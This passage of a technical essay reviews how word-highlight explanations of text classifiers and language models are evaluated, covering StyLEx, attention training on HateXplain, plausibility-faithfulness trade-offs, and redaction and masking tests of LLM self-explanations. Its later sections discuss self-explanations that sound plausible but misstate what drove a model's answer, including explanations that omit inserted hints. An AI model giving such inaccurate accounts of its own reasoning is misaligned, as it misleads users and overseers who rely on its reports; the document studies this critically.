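For fear, a BERT that saw about a third of each tweet scored slightly higher than one that saw all of it. This may be noise, or dropping irrelevant words may have helped. But StyLEx processes the whole tweet before it selects the words, so its selection can also reveal its own prediction, which the new BERT could learn to infer. With the words selected by integrated gradients, the F1 was 87.82, even though they included a word from the fear lexicon in only 16 per cent of the fear tweets. Other words may predict fear well, but the F1 may also overstate how useful the selected words are. Only 15 per cent of the test tweets express fear, and if the published F1 is an average of both classes weighted by size, a classifier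 that always predicted "no fear" would get 78.

Hayati and colleagues also asked people to compare StyLEx's highlights with those of integrated gradients. They took 20 texts for each of the eight styles and showed each text to three Mechanical Turk workers, once with each method's highlights, without telling them which was which. According to the paper's introduction, StyLEx won 72.5 per cent of the majority votes, which would be 116 of the 160 texts. The results section instead mentions "an overall gain of 27.5%", but 72.5 against 27.5 is a lead of 45 points. The 27.5 is probably the share that integrated gradients won.

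The workers chose which version showed better cues for identifying the style. This is a useful, direct measure of plausibility because it doesn't depend on a lexicon or an overlap formula. The paper calls it a study of understandability, but the workers did not have to predict what either model would do, so their votes don't show whether the highlights helped them understand the model.

### Training attention on hate speech

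Research on hate speech has produced several similar methods, mostly tested on HateXplain. The dataset's creators trained BERT's attention weights to match the annotators' averaged highlights, and later papers use this model as the baseline.

Masked rationale prediction (MRP), which Kim, Lee and Sohn introduced in 2022, has two stages. First, BERT receives a post with some of the human highlights and learns to predict the missing ones. Then it learns to label posts in the ordinary way, with no further penalty for ignoring the highlights. MRP therefore teaches the network about human highlights but never trains its attention weights to match them.

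*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* introduced supervised rational attention (SRA) in 2025. The version of BERT it uses has 144 attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights, and SRA trains just one of them to match the rationale. For a text of n words, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(a_i-r_i)^2$$

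where aᵢ is the share of the head's attention that goes to word i, and rᵢ is 1 for words in the rationale and 0 for the rest. In the football sentence, putting all the attention on "football" gives a penalty of 0.30. Splitting it evenly between "crowd" and "wonderful" gives 0.05, the lowest possible value. SRA multiplies the penalty by 10 and applies it only to offensive and hateful posts that have a rationale. The trained head's attention then serves as the explanation.

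In May 2026, Muscato and colleagues compared the three methods on HateXplain. The table adds the SRA paper's ordinary BERT, which was not trained on rationales. All four explanations come from attention weights.

| Model | IOU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
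| HateXplain baseline | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| MRP | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| SRA | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

IOU-F1 rises from 0.120 for the baseline to 0.539 for SRA. Comprehensiveness barely changes, from 0.424 to 0.417, and the difference is well within SRA's variation between training runs. Sufficiency improves from 0.160 to −0.013, so the highlighted words alone now preserve the prediction. MRP has the best comprehensiveness of the four, but its IOU-F1 is close to the baseline's. Plausibility and faithfulness therefore did not change together, and neither did the two measures of faithfulness.

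SRA's low comprehensiveness may partly reflect its short explanations. About 94 per cent of the words it highlights are in the human rationale, but they cover only 58 per cent of the rationale. The rationale words it misses stay in the text during the deletion test and can still support the prediction.

The baseline is also weak, since ordinary BERT beats it on all five measures. SRA still has a much higher IOU-F1 than ordinary BERT, but its AUPRC and comprehensiveness are slightly lower. SRA seems to separate a few rationale words very clearly from the rest of the text without ranking all the rationale words better.

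Part of the jump in IOU-F1 may come from how the papers calculate it. *Human Rationale Aggregation for Balancing Performance and Explainability in Text Classification*, by Tsukamoto and Li, reports a 2026 experiment on the same dataset with AUPRC values as high as 0.873 but no IOU-F1 above 0.144. SRA has a lower AUPRC and nearly four times the IOU-F1, which would be surprising if both papers had calculated IOU-F1 with the same program. SRA's IOU-F1 also rises steeply when only the weight of the penalty increases, so the direction of the change is not in doubt.

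On the Portuguese collection HateBRXplain, SRA did improve on MRP in both plausibility (an IOU-F1 of 0.716 against 0.447) and faithfulness (a comprehensiveness of 0.454 against 0.158). But SHAP, applied to an ordinary classifier for the same data, had a comprehensiveness of 0.846 and an IOU-F1 of 0.660. SHAP's built-in advantage on deletion tests may not explain such a large gap in comprehensiveness.

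Muscato and colleagues also tested faithfulness without a cut-off, by weakening each word in proportion to its attention score. On this test, MRP beat SRA on sufficiency too on HateXplain, at 0.145 against 0.283. Across about ten versions of the models, the correlation between AUPRC and comprehensiveness measured this way was −0.28 on HateXplain and −0.12 on HateBRXplain. With so few versions, only a correlation beyond about ±0.63 would be distinguishable from chance, so these results don't establish a conflict between plausibility and faithfulness.

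Another limit of the comparison is that it treats attention as the explanation, and Muscato and colleagues acknowledge that attention may not capture how a model reasons. They also used one fixed random seed, so their results don't show how much the scores vary between training runs. Their main figures for the three existing methods match those in the SRA paper to the third decimal, even though SRA's figures there were averages over five runs. The agreement is therefore probably not an independent replication.

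### Changed classifiers or changed highlights

Some of the results suggest that the highlights change much more than the classifier does. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales*, raising the weight of SRA's penalty from 0 to 100 increases IOU-F1 from 0.019 to 0.572, while the F1 for the labels stays between 0.67 and 0.69. The model's ability to tell toxic from normal posts that mention identity groups also hardly changes (0.717 without the penalty and 0.716 with the largest one, where 0.5 is chance). Training any of the 12 heads in the same layer gives an IOU-F1 between 0.53 and 0.55. Apparently almost any head can learn to highlight the right words while the rest of the network labels posts about as well as before. This doesn't prove that the trained head has no effect on the labels, because a classifier can change how it reaches its labels without losing accuracy.

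Explaining the trained classifier with a second method is a better check. The SRA paper reports such results for a recurrent network from the HateXplain experiments. Training the network's attention on rationales raised the AUPRC of its attention weights from 0.643 to 0.841, but raised that of LIME's scores only from 0.650 to 0.685. The classifier's behaviour seems to have moved a little towards human cues, much less than its attention did. For BERT, the same training lowered both AUPRCs.

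In one of the paper's examples, the writer of a harmless post uses a reclaimed racial slur for a friend. SRA correctly labels the post as normal, but gives more than 99 per cent of the head's attention to the slur. The paper presents this as a sign that the model understands the word in context. But it is a strange explanation of the label "normal", because the slur is the strongest evidence against that label. The head learned only from offensive and hateful posts, so it may simply find words that annotators would mark in such posts, whatever label the classifier assigns.

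Muscato and colleagues give an example of how closely the highlights follow the training target. For the post about immigration that three annotators marked differently, a version of SRA trained on majority votes highlighted exactly the six words that most annotators had marked. A version trained on graded scores highlighted all nine words that anyone had marked. The first version classified the post as hate speech and the second as offensive, so the training target may have affected the labels too. Across all the English posts, the highlights of two such versions had an average intersection-over-union of only 0.42.

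### What agreement costs in accuracy

Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, avoid training the highlights directly. They keep the explanation method out of the loss because they don't want to "teach the model how to tweak the explainer". Instead, they train the classifier to respond more strongly to the human rationale than to random words from the same text:

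$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rationale}}=-\ln\frac{e^{g(\text{rationale})}}{\sum_j e^{g(\text{selection}_j)}}$$

Here g is the classifier's raw score for the correct label, and the sum covers the rationale and several random selections of words. Suppose "crowd wonderful" has a raw joy score of 2, and two random selections, "football match" and "was but", have scores of 1 and 0. The loss is 0.41. If the classifier has learned to associate football with joy and gives "football match" a score of 3, the loss is 1.35. Reducing the loss requires changing how the classifier responds to the words themselves, at least when they appear in short fragments.

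Resck and colleagues expect this to reduce accuracy somewhat, because rationales are unlike the full texts in the test data. They therefore give the two losses weights that add up to 1, train a model for each of many pairs of weights, and keep the Pareto-optimal models. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model is at least as good on both accuracy and plausibility and better on one of them. Plausibility improved significantly in experiments on hate speech, tweets and film reviews, using small versions of BERT and a simpler classifier, while performance fell only slightly and sometimes negligibly. Whoever uses the model can then choose explicitly how much accuracy to give up.

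Tsukamoto and Li found a similar trade-off when they varied how to combine the three HateXplain rationales. They trained BERT to predict the combined rationale along with the label:

| Rationale used in training | Accuracy | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three annotators | 0.697 | 0.448 | 0.494 |
| Words that all three marked | 0.685 | 0.531 | 0.554 |
| Words that a majority marked | 0.684 | 0.562 | 0.558 |
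| Words that anyone marked | 0.676 | 0.579 | 0.573 |
| A random choice among the previous three for each text, renewed in every pass | 0.690 | 0.569 | 0.526 |

The average gives the best accuracy and the worst overlap, and the union gives the reverse. The average, the union and the random choice are Pareto-optimal on these two measures, and the random choice beats the remaining two options on both. In the first four rows, comprehensiveness rises with overlap, so the more plausible explanations also look more faithful. However, each row comes from a single training run, and SRA's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.007 over five runs on the same dataset, so differences of one or two points may be partly chance.

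Training a model to highlight the words people highlight doesn't always lower its accuracy. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) added a rationale penalty to classifiers for HateXplain and for BullySent, a collection of about 6,400 posts that mix Hindi and English. They trained a separate model for each of four ways of computing the penalty: LIME, integrated gradients, gradient times input and attention. With attention, F1 rose from 0.82 to 0.84 on HateXplain and from 0.83 to 0.85 on BullySent. These gains are small, and Qureshi and colleagues tried nine weights for the penalty, while the ordinary classifier had no such setting to tune.

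On HateXplain, the method that agreed best with people again differed from the one that did best on deletion. The model trained with attention had the highest token F1, at 0.58 to 0.60 depending on how the program selected the words. The model trained with integrated gradients had a token F1 of only 0.39 to 0.44, but removing its highlighted words lowered its confidence most, by 0.72 to 0.74.

Qureshi and colleagues say that the penalty improves plausibility and faithfulness, but their table can't support the claim because it leaves those scores blank for the ordinary classifier. The paper also doesn't explain how a penalty computed from LIME could pass through LIME's separate linear model and change the classifier. If the penalty couldn't change the classifier, that might be why LIME's token F1 on HateXplain was only about 0.2.

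### Testing the case for robustness

The best argument for training on rationales is that it could make classifiers more robust. A classifier that has learned to associate "football" with joy or "congress" with disgust will make mistakes when people discuss those topics in a different mood. Training on human highlights could teach it to rely on words that express the emotion instead. It should then do better on texts from other sources, where topics no longer predict the same emotions.

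Hayati and colleagues tested StyLEx on such texts: company emails for politeness, product reviews for sentiment, another collection of tweets for offensiveness, and Reddit comments for the emotions. They report a higher F1 than ordinary BERT for all styles, but in their table F1 for joy falls from 75.20 to 74.26. Politeness gained 2.7 points, and none of the other six styles gained as much as 0.6.

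They explain the gain in politeness by the many misleading content words in the original training data, which is just what the argument for robustness predicts. But the gain reverses when a different pretrained model replaces BERT:

| Pretrained model | Politeness, ordinary classifier | Politeness, StyLEx | Average change over eight styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71.45 | 74.18 | +0.4 |
| RoBERTa | 72.08 | 69.27 | −0.3 |
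| XLNet | 68.84 | 67.28 | 0.0 |
| T5 | 70.76 | 68.14 | −0.5 |

If avoiding topic words explained the improvement, the other three models should have improved too, unless they relied on topic words less to begin with. Human cues can also mislead models. StyLEx labelled the request "please put them all back are you on dsl" as polite and highlighted "please", whereas ordinary BERT labelled it impolite, matching the dataset's label.

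StyLEx's highlighted words did carry over well to the new texts. In the sufficiency test on these texts, they beat the words from integrated gradients by 15.5 points on average, and by 65.26 to 35.85 for fear. StyLEx can evidently find words that signal a style across different sources, but it labels whole texts hardly better than an ordinary BERT. Ordinary BERT may already have used those words alongside the topic cues, or StyLEx's sentence classifier may still rely mainly on the hidden states and little on the words it highlights. Replacing "football" with "chess" in a set of test sentences and checking how often each model's label changes would help to decide between these explanations.

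## When a language model names its own important words

StyLEx needed several hundred highlighted texts before it could produce human-looking highlights, but a chat model needs none. A user can ask it to label a text and then to list the words that decided the label. This list is called an extractive self-explanation because the model is explaining its own answer and is supposed to take the words from the text. A program can score the list against a lexicon or human rationales, like any other top-k words. But the list is produced differently, so a high score can mean something different.

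### A list without attribution scores

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, asked models to list the most important words for determining a paragraph's sentiment, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". The model generates this list as it would any other text, without computing gradients or deleting words to test their effect. The computation that produced the label may influence the list, but it isn't guaranteed to. Because the prompt is about the paragraph's sentiment rather than the model's own decision, a model could also answer it well with no information about how it reached its label.

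A language model's list of important words usually comes without scores, which rules out Pearson's r unless every listed word counts as 1 and every other word as 0. The prompt can ask for scores too, but Madsen and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT give an importance score for each word and a confidence for each label, and found that neither was well calibrated. The model also decides how long the list is, unless the prompt sets a limit. Since longer lists get more lexicon hits by chance, comparing a model's own list with three words from LIME can be unfair to either.

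A bigger difference is that the list can contain words that aren't in the text. Suppose a model explains the label joy for "The football match was dull but the crowd was wonderful" with "crowd, wonderful, cheerful", and the human rationale is {crowd, wonderful}. Token F1 is 1 if the scoring program ignores "cheerful" and 0.80 if it counts it as an error. The problem is worse with a lexicon, because "cheerful" would count as a hit even on a text with no joy words. The coverage ceiling holds only for explanations made of words from the text, so a self-explanation could score above it. Anyone scoring such lists should first match them to the text and report how many words had no match.

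### Why the lists look human

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that self-explanations are "plausible by default". Language models learn from trillions of words (or pieces of words) written by people, which rewards them for writing what a person would write. Many are then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's replies and training makes highly rated replies more likely. The raters can judge whether a reply is coherent but can't see how the model arrived at it. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this effectively optimises for plausibility and may even work against faithfulness.

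One of their examples is the sentence "The movie was boring but visually ok", for which a model might name "boring" as the reason for a negative label. People would accept this explanation, but a model that had never classified the sentence could also give it, because people who explain negative labels tend to point to words like "boring".

This position paper has no measurements. Its point about human-written text seems stronger to me than its point about human feedback, at least for word lists, since raters presumably see few of them. The GPT-4 rankings that Lu and Ma used in place of human judgements are also some evidence for the point about human-written text. They matched a researcher's rankings fairly closely, although GPT-4 was given the labels, so a model can evidently produce human-looking lists without having a decision of its own to explain.

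The lists could still often be right about the model. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model could explain itself correctly without any insight into its own workings. If it both labels texts and explains labels much as people do, its explanations will fit its behaviour. This is probably why GPT-4's rankings did fairly well on deletion tests of BERT. But this only works where the model relies on the cues people would use. A model that labelled the football sentence "joy" because of the word "football" would probably still list "wonderful".

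Agreement with people also depends on how many of the listed words are compared. Divya Venkatesh, Jaiswal and Nanda (2024), in *Comparing human text classification performance and explainability*, compared words that a prompted language model named, words that LIME picked for a conventional classifier, and words identified by tracking people's eyes as they read. For both the language model and the classifier, the top three words agreed with the human ones more than later words did. Short lists may therefore look more human whichever method produces them. Eye movements are an imperfect standard, though, because people also look at words that are surprising or hard to read.

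### Taking the listed words away

Madsen and colleagues tested the lists by redaction, which is close to comprehensiveness but needs no probabilities. For sentiment, it works like this:

1. The model labels a film review as positive, negative, neutral or unknown.
2. The model lists the words without which the sentiment can't be determined.
3. A program replaces those words in the review with the marker "REDACTED".
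4. In a new chat, so that the earlier conversation has no influence, the model labels the redacted review.

If the model can no longer classify the review, the list counts as faithful. In both rounds, the prompt includes a note that words may be missing, so "unknown" is a natural answer when they are. A model's score is the share of its lists that count as faithful.

The test covered IMDB film reviews, two sets of multiple-choice questions about short stories (bAbI-1 and MCTest), and pairs of texts where the first may or may not imply the second (RTE). The models were Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion), and Mistral (7 billion).

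The results varied widely by model and task. The large Llama 2's word lists were faithful only on RTE and bAbI-1. bAbI-1 is an easy case, since a person needs only two words of the story, a name and a place, to answer the question. Mistral, a tenth the size of the large Llama 2, did far better than every other model on film reviews. The small Llama 2 and Falcon models did very poorly. In a variant of the test, the models did the redacting. This made little difference for the large Llama 2, but the large Falcon did much better than the others on film reviews and MCTest. Madsen and colleagues conclude that self-explanations can't be trusted in general.

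They also reworded the request for the large Llama 2, asking in one version what "you" would consider important and in another what "a human" would. The share of faithful lists hardly changed. One would expect this if the model answers both questions from its knowledge of how people read texts, but similar averages don't prove that the lists were the same.

To pass this test, a list must contain words without which the model can't determine the sentiment. This is a stronger requirement than that the words influenced the label, so a list can fail even if its words mattered. Suppose a model calls the football sentence positive and lists only "wonderful". Without that word the sentence reads "The football match was dull but the crowd was REDACTED", and the model might now answer "negative". The word clearly mattered, but on a strict reading the list fails because the model can still classify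 the sentence. Failure is more likely with long film reviews because they contain many opinions, and the list has to include nearly all of them.

A pass can also be misleading. A model could redact the whole text and pass every time, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. A model may also answer "unknown" by imitating what a person would say. If its list contains "dull" and "wonderful", the redacted sentence has lost everything a person would look for. The model may then answer "unknown" because words are visibly missing, even if "football" decided the original label. Redacting "football" alone and checking whether the label changes would reveal this.

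Madsen and colleagues discarded every text that the model had labelled wrongly. This made sense for another kind of explanation they tested, in which the model edits a text to reverse its label, because a wrong starting label can make an unedited text pass. The reason is much weaker for word lists, and a convincing list would do the most harm on the texts they discarded. The models also date from 2023, and far more capable ones have appeared since, so the results are a better guide to how much self-explanations can vary than to how faithful they are today.

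### Did the quoted words matter?

In January 2026, Hu and Lee, in *HateXScore*, proposed a similar check for hate speech. They had seven language models, from Gemma 2B to GPT-4o, label posts as hateful or not and explain each label in ordinary prose. Their program finds the words of the post that the explanation repeats, masks them, and measures how far the model's probability of "hateful" moves. Writing p for that probability, the score is

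$$\mathrm{QF}=\begin{cases}|p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{masked}}| & \text{if the model predicts hateful}\\ 1-|p_{\text{original}}-p_{\text{masked}}| & \text{if it predicts not hateful}\end{cases}$$

An explanation scores 0 if it quotes nothing or quotes the whole post. This prevents an explanation from scoring well by having the entire post masked, but one that repeats most of a post still has an advantage over one that repeats a single phrase. If masking a quoted insult lowers the probability that the post is hateful from 0.90 to 0.35, the quotation scores 0.55. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so the quotation would score the same if masking it raised the probability by 0.55.

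This score makes up a quarter of HateXScore. The other three quarters measure whether the explanation states a conclusion, whether it names the group under attack, and whether all this is consistent with the label. The consistency rule doesn't seem to fit the formula above, because it accepts a "not hateful" label only if QF is below 0.3 and the explanation names no protected group. A harmless quotation that changes nothing has a QF near 1, which is a good score under the formula but fails the consistency rule. The published formulas may contain an error that is not in the program. Until that is clear, the scores for hateful predictions are easier to interpret.

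On two collections of openly hateful posts, HateXplain and HateCheck, GPT-4o had the highest overall score, and its quotations mostly mattered to the label. Mistral 7B and the smallest Gemma often quoted irrelevant passages or failed to connect their quotations with the label, though their accuracy was competitive.

Hu and Lee also report strong agreement between HateXScore and people. Three experts with moderation experience read 600 of GPT-4o's explanations and judged, among other things, whether the quoted text had affected the classification. They saw the post, the label and the explanation, but nothing that showed what the label depended on, so they could only judge whether the quotation *ought* to have affected it. Agreement with them therefore supports the score as a measure of plausibility, but evidence of faithfulness has to come from the masking.

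### Training a model to mention what changed its answer

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reward a model for explanations that agree with its own behaviour, whereas methods that train highlights on human rationales reward agreement with people. They insert a word into a text and record whether the model's answer changes. In one illustration, the model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and answers that he wanted to help. When "secretly" is inserted before "stayed", it answers that he wanted to take the credit. An explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly" because inserting the word changed the answer. If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should leave the word out.

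Training uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several explanations of an answer and receives a reward for each one that follows this rule, which makes it more likely to write explanations of that kind. The method uses no human highlights. The explanations are sentences, but the test checks only whether they contain the inserted word, so it tests word-level evidence. A second experiment inserts a hint, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A".

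To measure success, Cheah and colleagues correlate two yes-or-no facts, whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. For counts in the four possible cases, this correlation is

$$\phi=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

where a is the number of insertions that changed the answer and appear in the explanation, b the number that changed it but don't appear, c the number that changed nothing but appear anyway, and d the number that neither changed the answer nor appear. Suppose 50 of 100 insertions changed the answer. If the explanations mention 40 of these and 10 of the others, φ is 0.60. Mentioning every insertion, or none, earns no credit. The formula then has a zero in the denominator, and Cheah and colleagues count such cases as a correlation of zero.

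Before training, the correlations were close to zero. After training, the correlations for inserted words rose to 0.536 for Llama 3.1 and 0.404 for Qwen3, both with 8 billion parameters. If the two kinds of error were equally common, the explanations would be correct for 77 and 70 per cent of the inserted words, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. For hints, the reported correlations are 0.664 and 0.607. These need checking, because the paper gives the same two numbers for a separate experiment, in which the models learned to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer.

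In that separate experiment, the models learned to detect influential insertions fairly well, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552 for inserted words. But when they had to explain an answer, they often gave generic explanations, such as that the word had not affected the decision. A model may be able to report an influence in one format but omit it in another, so an unfaithful word list doesn't prove that the model lacks the relevant information.

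The ability carried over to question sets that the models had not trained on, but hardly to other kinds of insertion. Llama 3.1, trained on inserted words, reached only 0.178 on hints, and there was no comparable transfer in the other direction or with Qwen3. This is a serious limit for word lists, because in ordinary use the influential word is part of the original text. It is not known whether a model trained this way would report relying on "football" in a tweet about a match.

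Cheah and colleagues caution that part of the gain could come from the model's answers shifting towards outdated labels, because they decided which insertions were influential before training and did not update those labels as the model changed. They did not measure how plausible the explanations were, but the trained models wrote shorter ones, especially when the explanations mentioned no influence. Readers might find these less convincing even where they are more accurate.

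### Do word lists help anyone predict the model?

Another way to judge an explanation is to test whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next, a property called simulatability. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used the language model GPT-5-mini as the predictor. Given a passage, a question and a smaller model's answer, GPT-5-mini predicted the smaller model's answer to a second question about the same passage. It then repeated the prediction with an explanation of the first answer included. The table gives the change in the percentage of exactly correct predictions over 1,204 pairs of questions.

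| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word, from an attribution method | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most important sentence, from the same method | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Self-explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Single words were no help, and going from one word to three added little. Self-explanations written after the answer helped slightly, and whole sentences from the attribution method helped much more. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but one model's reasoning also helped predict other models' behavior, which means much of its value came from information about the passage. Fluency alone contributed little, since having a language model rewrite the attribution method's evidence as a smooth sentence added only 1.7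 to 2.4 points.

I don't think this shows that word lists are useless for explaining classifiers. The task was answering questions about a passage, where the words behind one answer may be irrelevant to the next question. In classification, the same word can matter in thousands of texts, and someone who learns that "football" pushes a model towards predicting joy can predict many of its mistakes. Hong and Roth also took their words from an attribution method, so a list written by the model itself has yet to be tested in the same way.

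Madsen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which people found self-explanations very convincing. However, how convincing the explanations were did not correlate with how well they helped people predict the model's behavior.

### Explanations of the text and explanations of the decision

A plausible list of important words can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the model arrived at its label. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The student needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model had memorised the answer. Similarly, someone learning English who asks why a message sounds rude wants to know which words are rude, so a list that agrees with human rationales is a good answer.

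In another example from Agarwal and colleagues, a model predicts epilepsy and its explanation lists blood-cell counts and serotonin, but the prediction was actually based on the number of days since the patient's last visit. Like the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, the doctor gets no warning that the explanation is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues therefore argue that the choice between plausibility and faithfulness should depend on the use, and that faithfulness is essential in medicine, finance and law.

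Madsen and colleagues take a stricter view from Jacovi and Goldberg. They call an explanation a rationalization if it was written by a person or by a model that learned from human explanations. A rationalization may help convince someone of a prediction, but they say it should not be used to explain the model, because people have no insight into how the model works. Language models are trained on a vast number of human explanations, so on this view most self-explanations would be suspect from the start.

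The objection is weaker when the same network produces both the label and the list. As Madsen and colleagues note, such a network could in principle draw on whatever produced the label, which an outside annotator cannot do. They also cite earlier research that found models were poor at predicting their own behaviour. Cheah and colleagues' results suggest that training can improve this ability, at least for inserted words. Rejecting every self-explanation because the model wrote it would exclude even a list that had passed good deletion tests.

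It seems more reasonable to treat the list as a guess about the model and test it on the same text. If a moderation system lists two words as its reason for removing a post, one can delete them and rerun the system, then repeat this with other words from the post. Without such a test, the system could still label the two words "possibly offensive words in this post" for the moderator, but not "why this post was removed".
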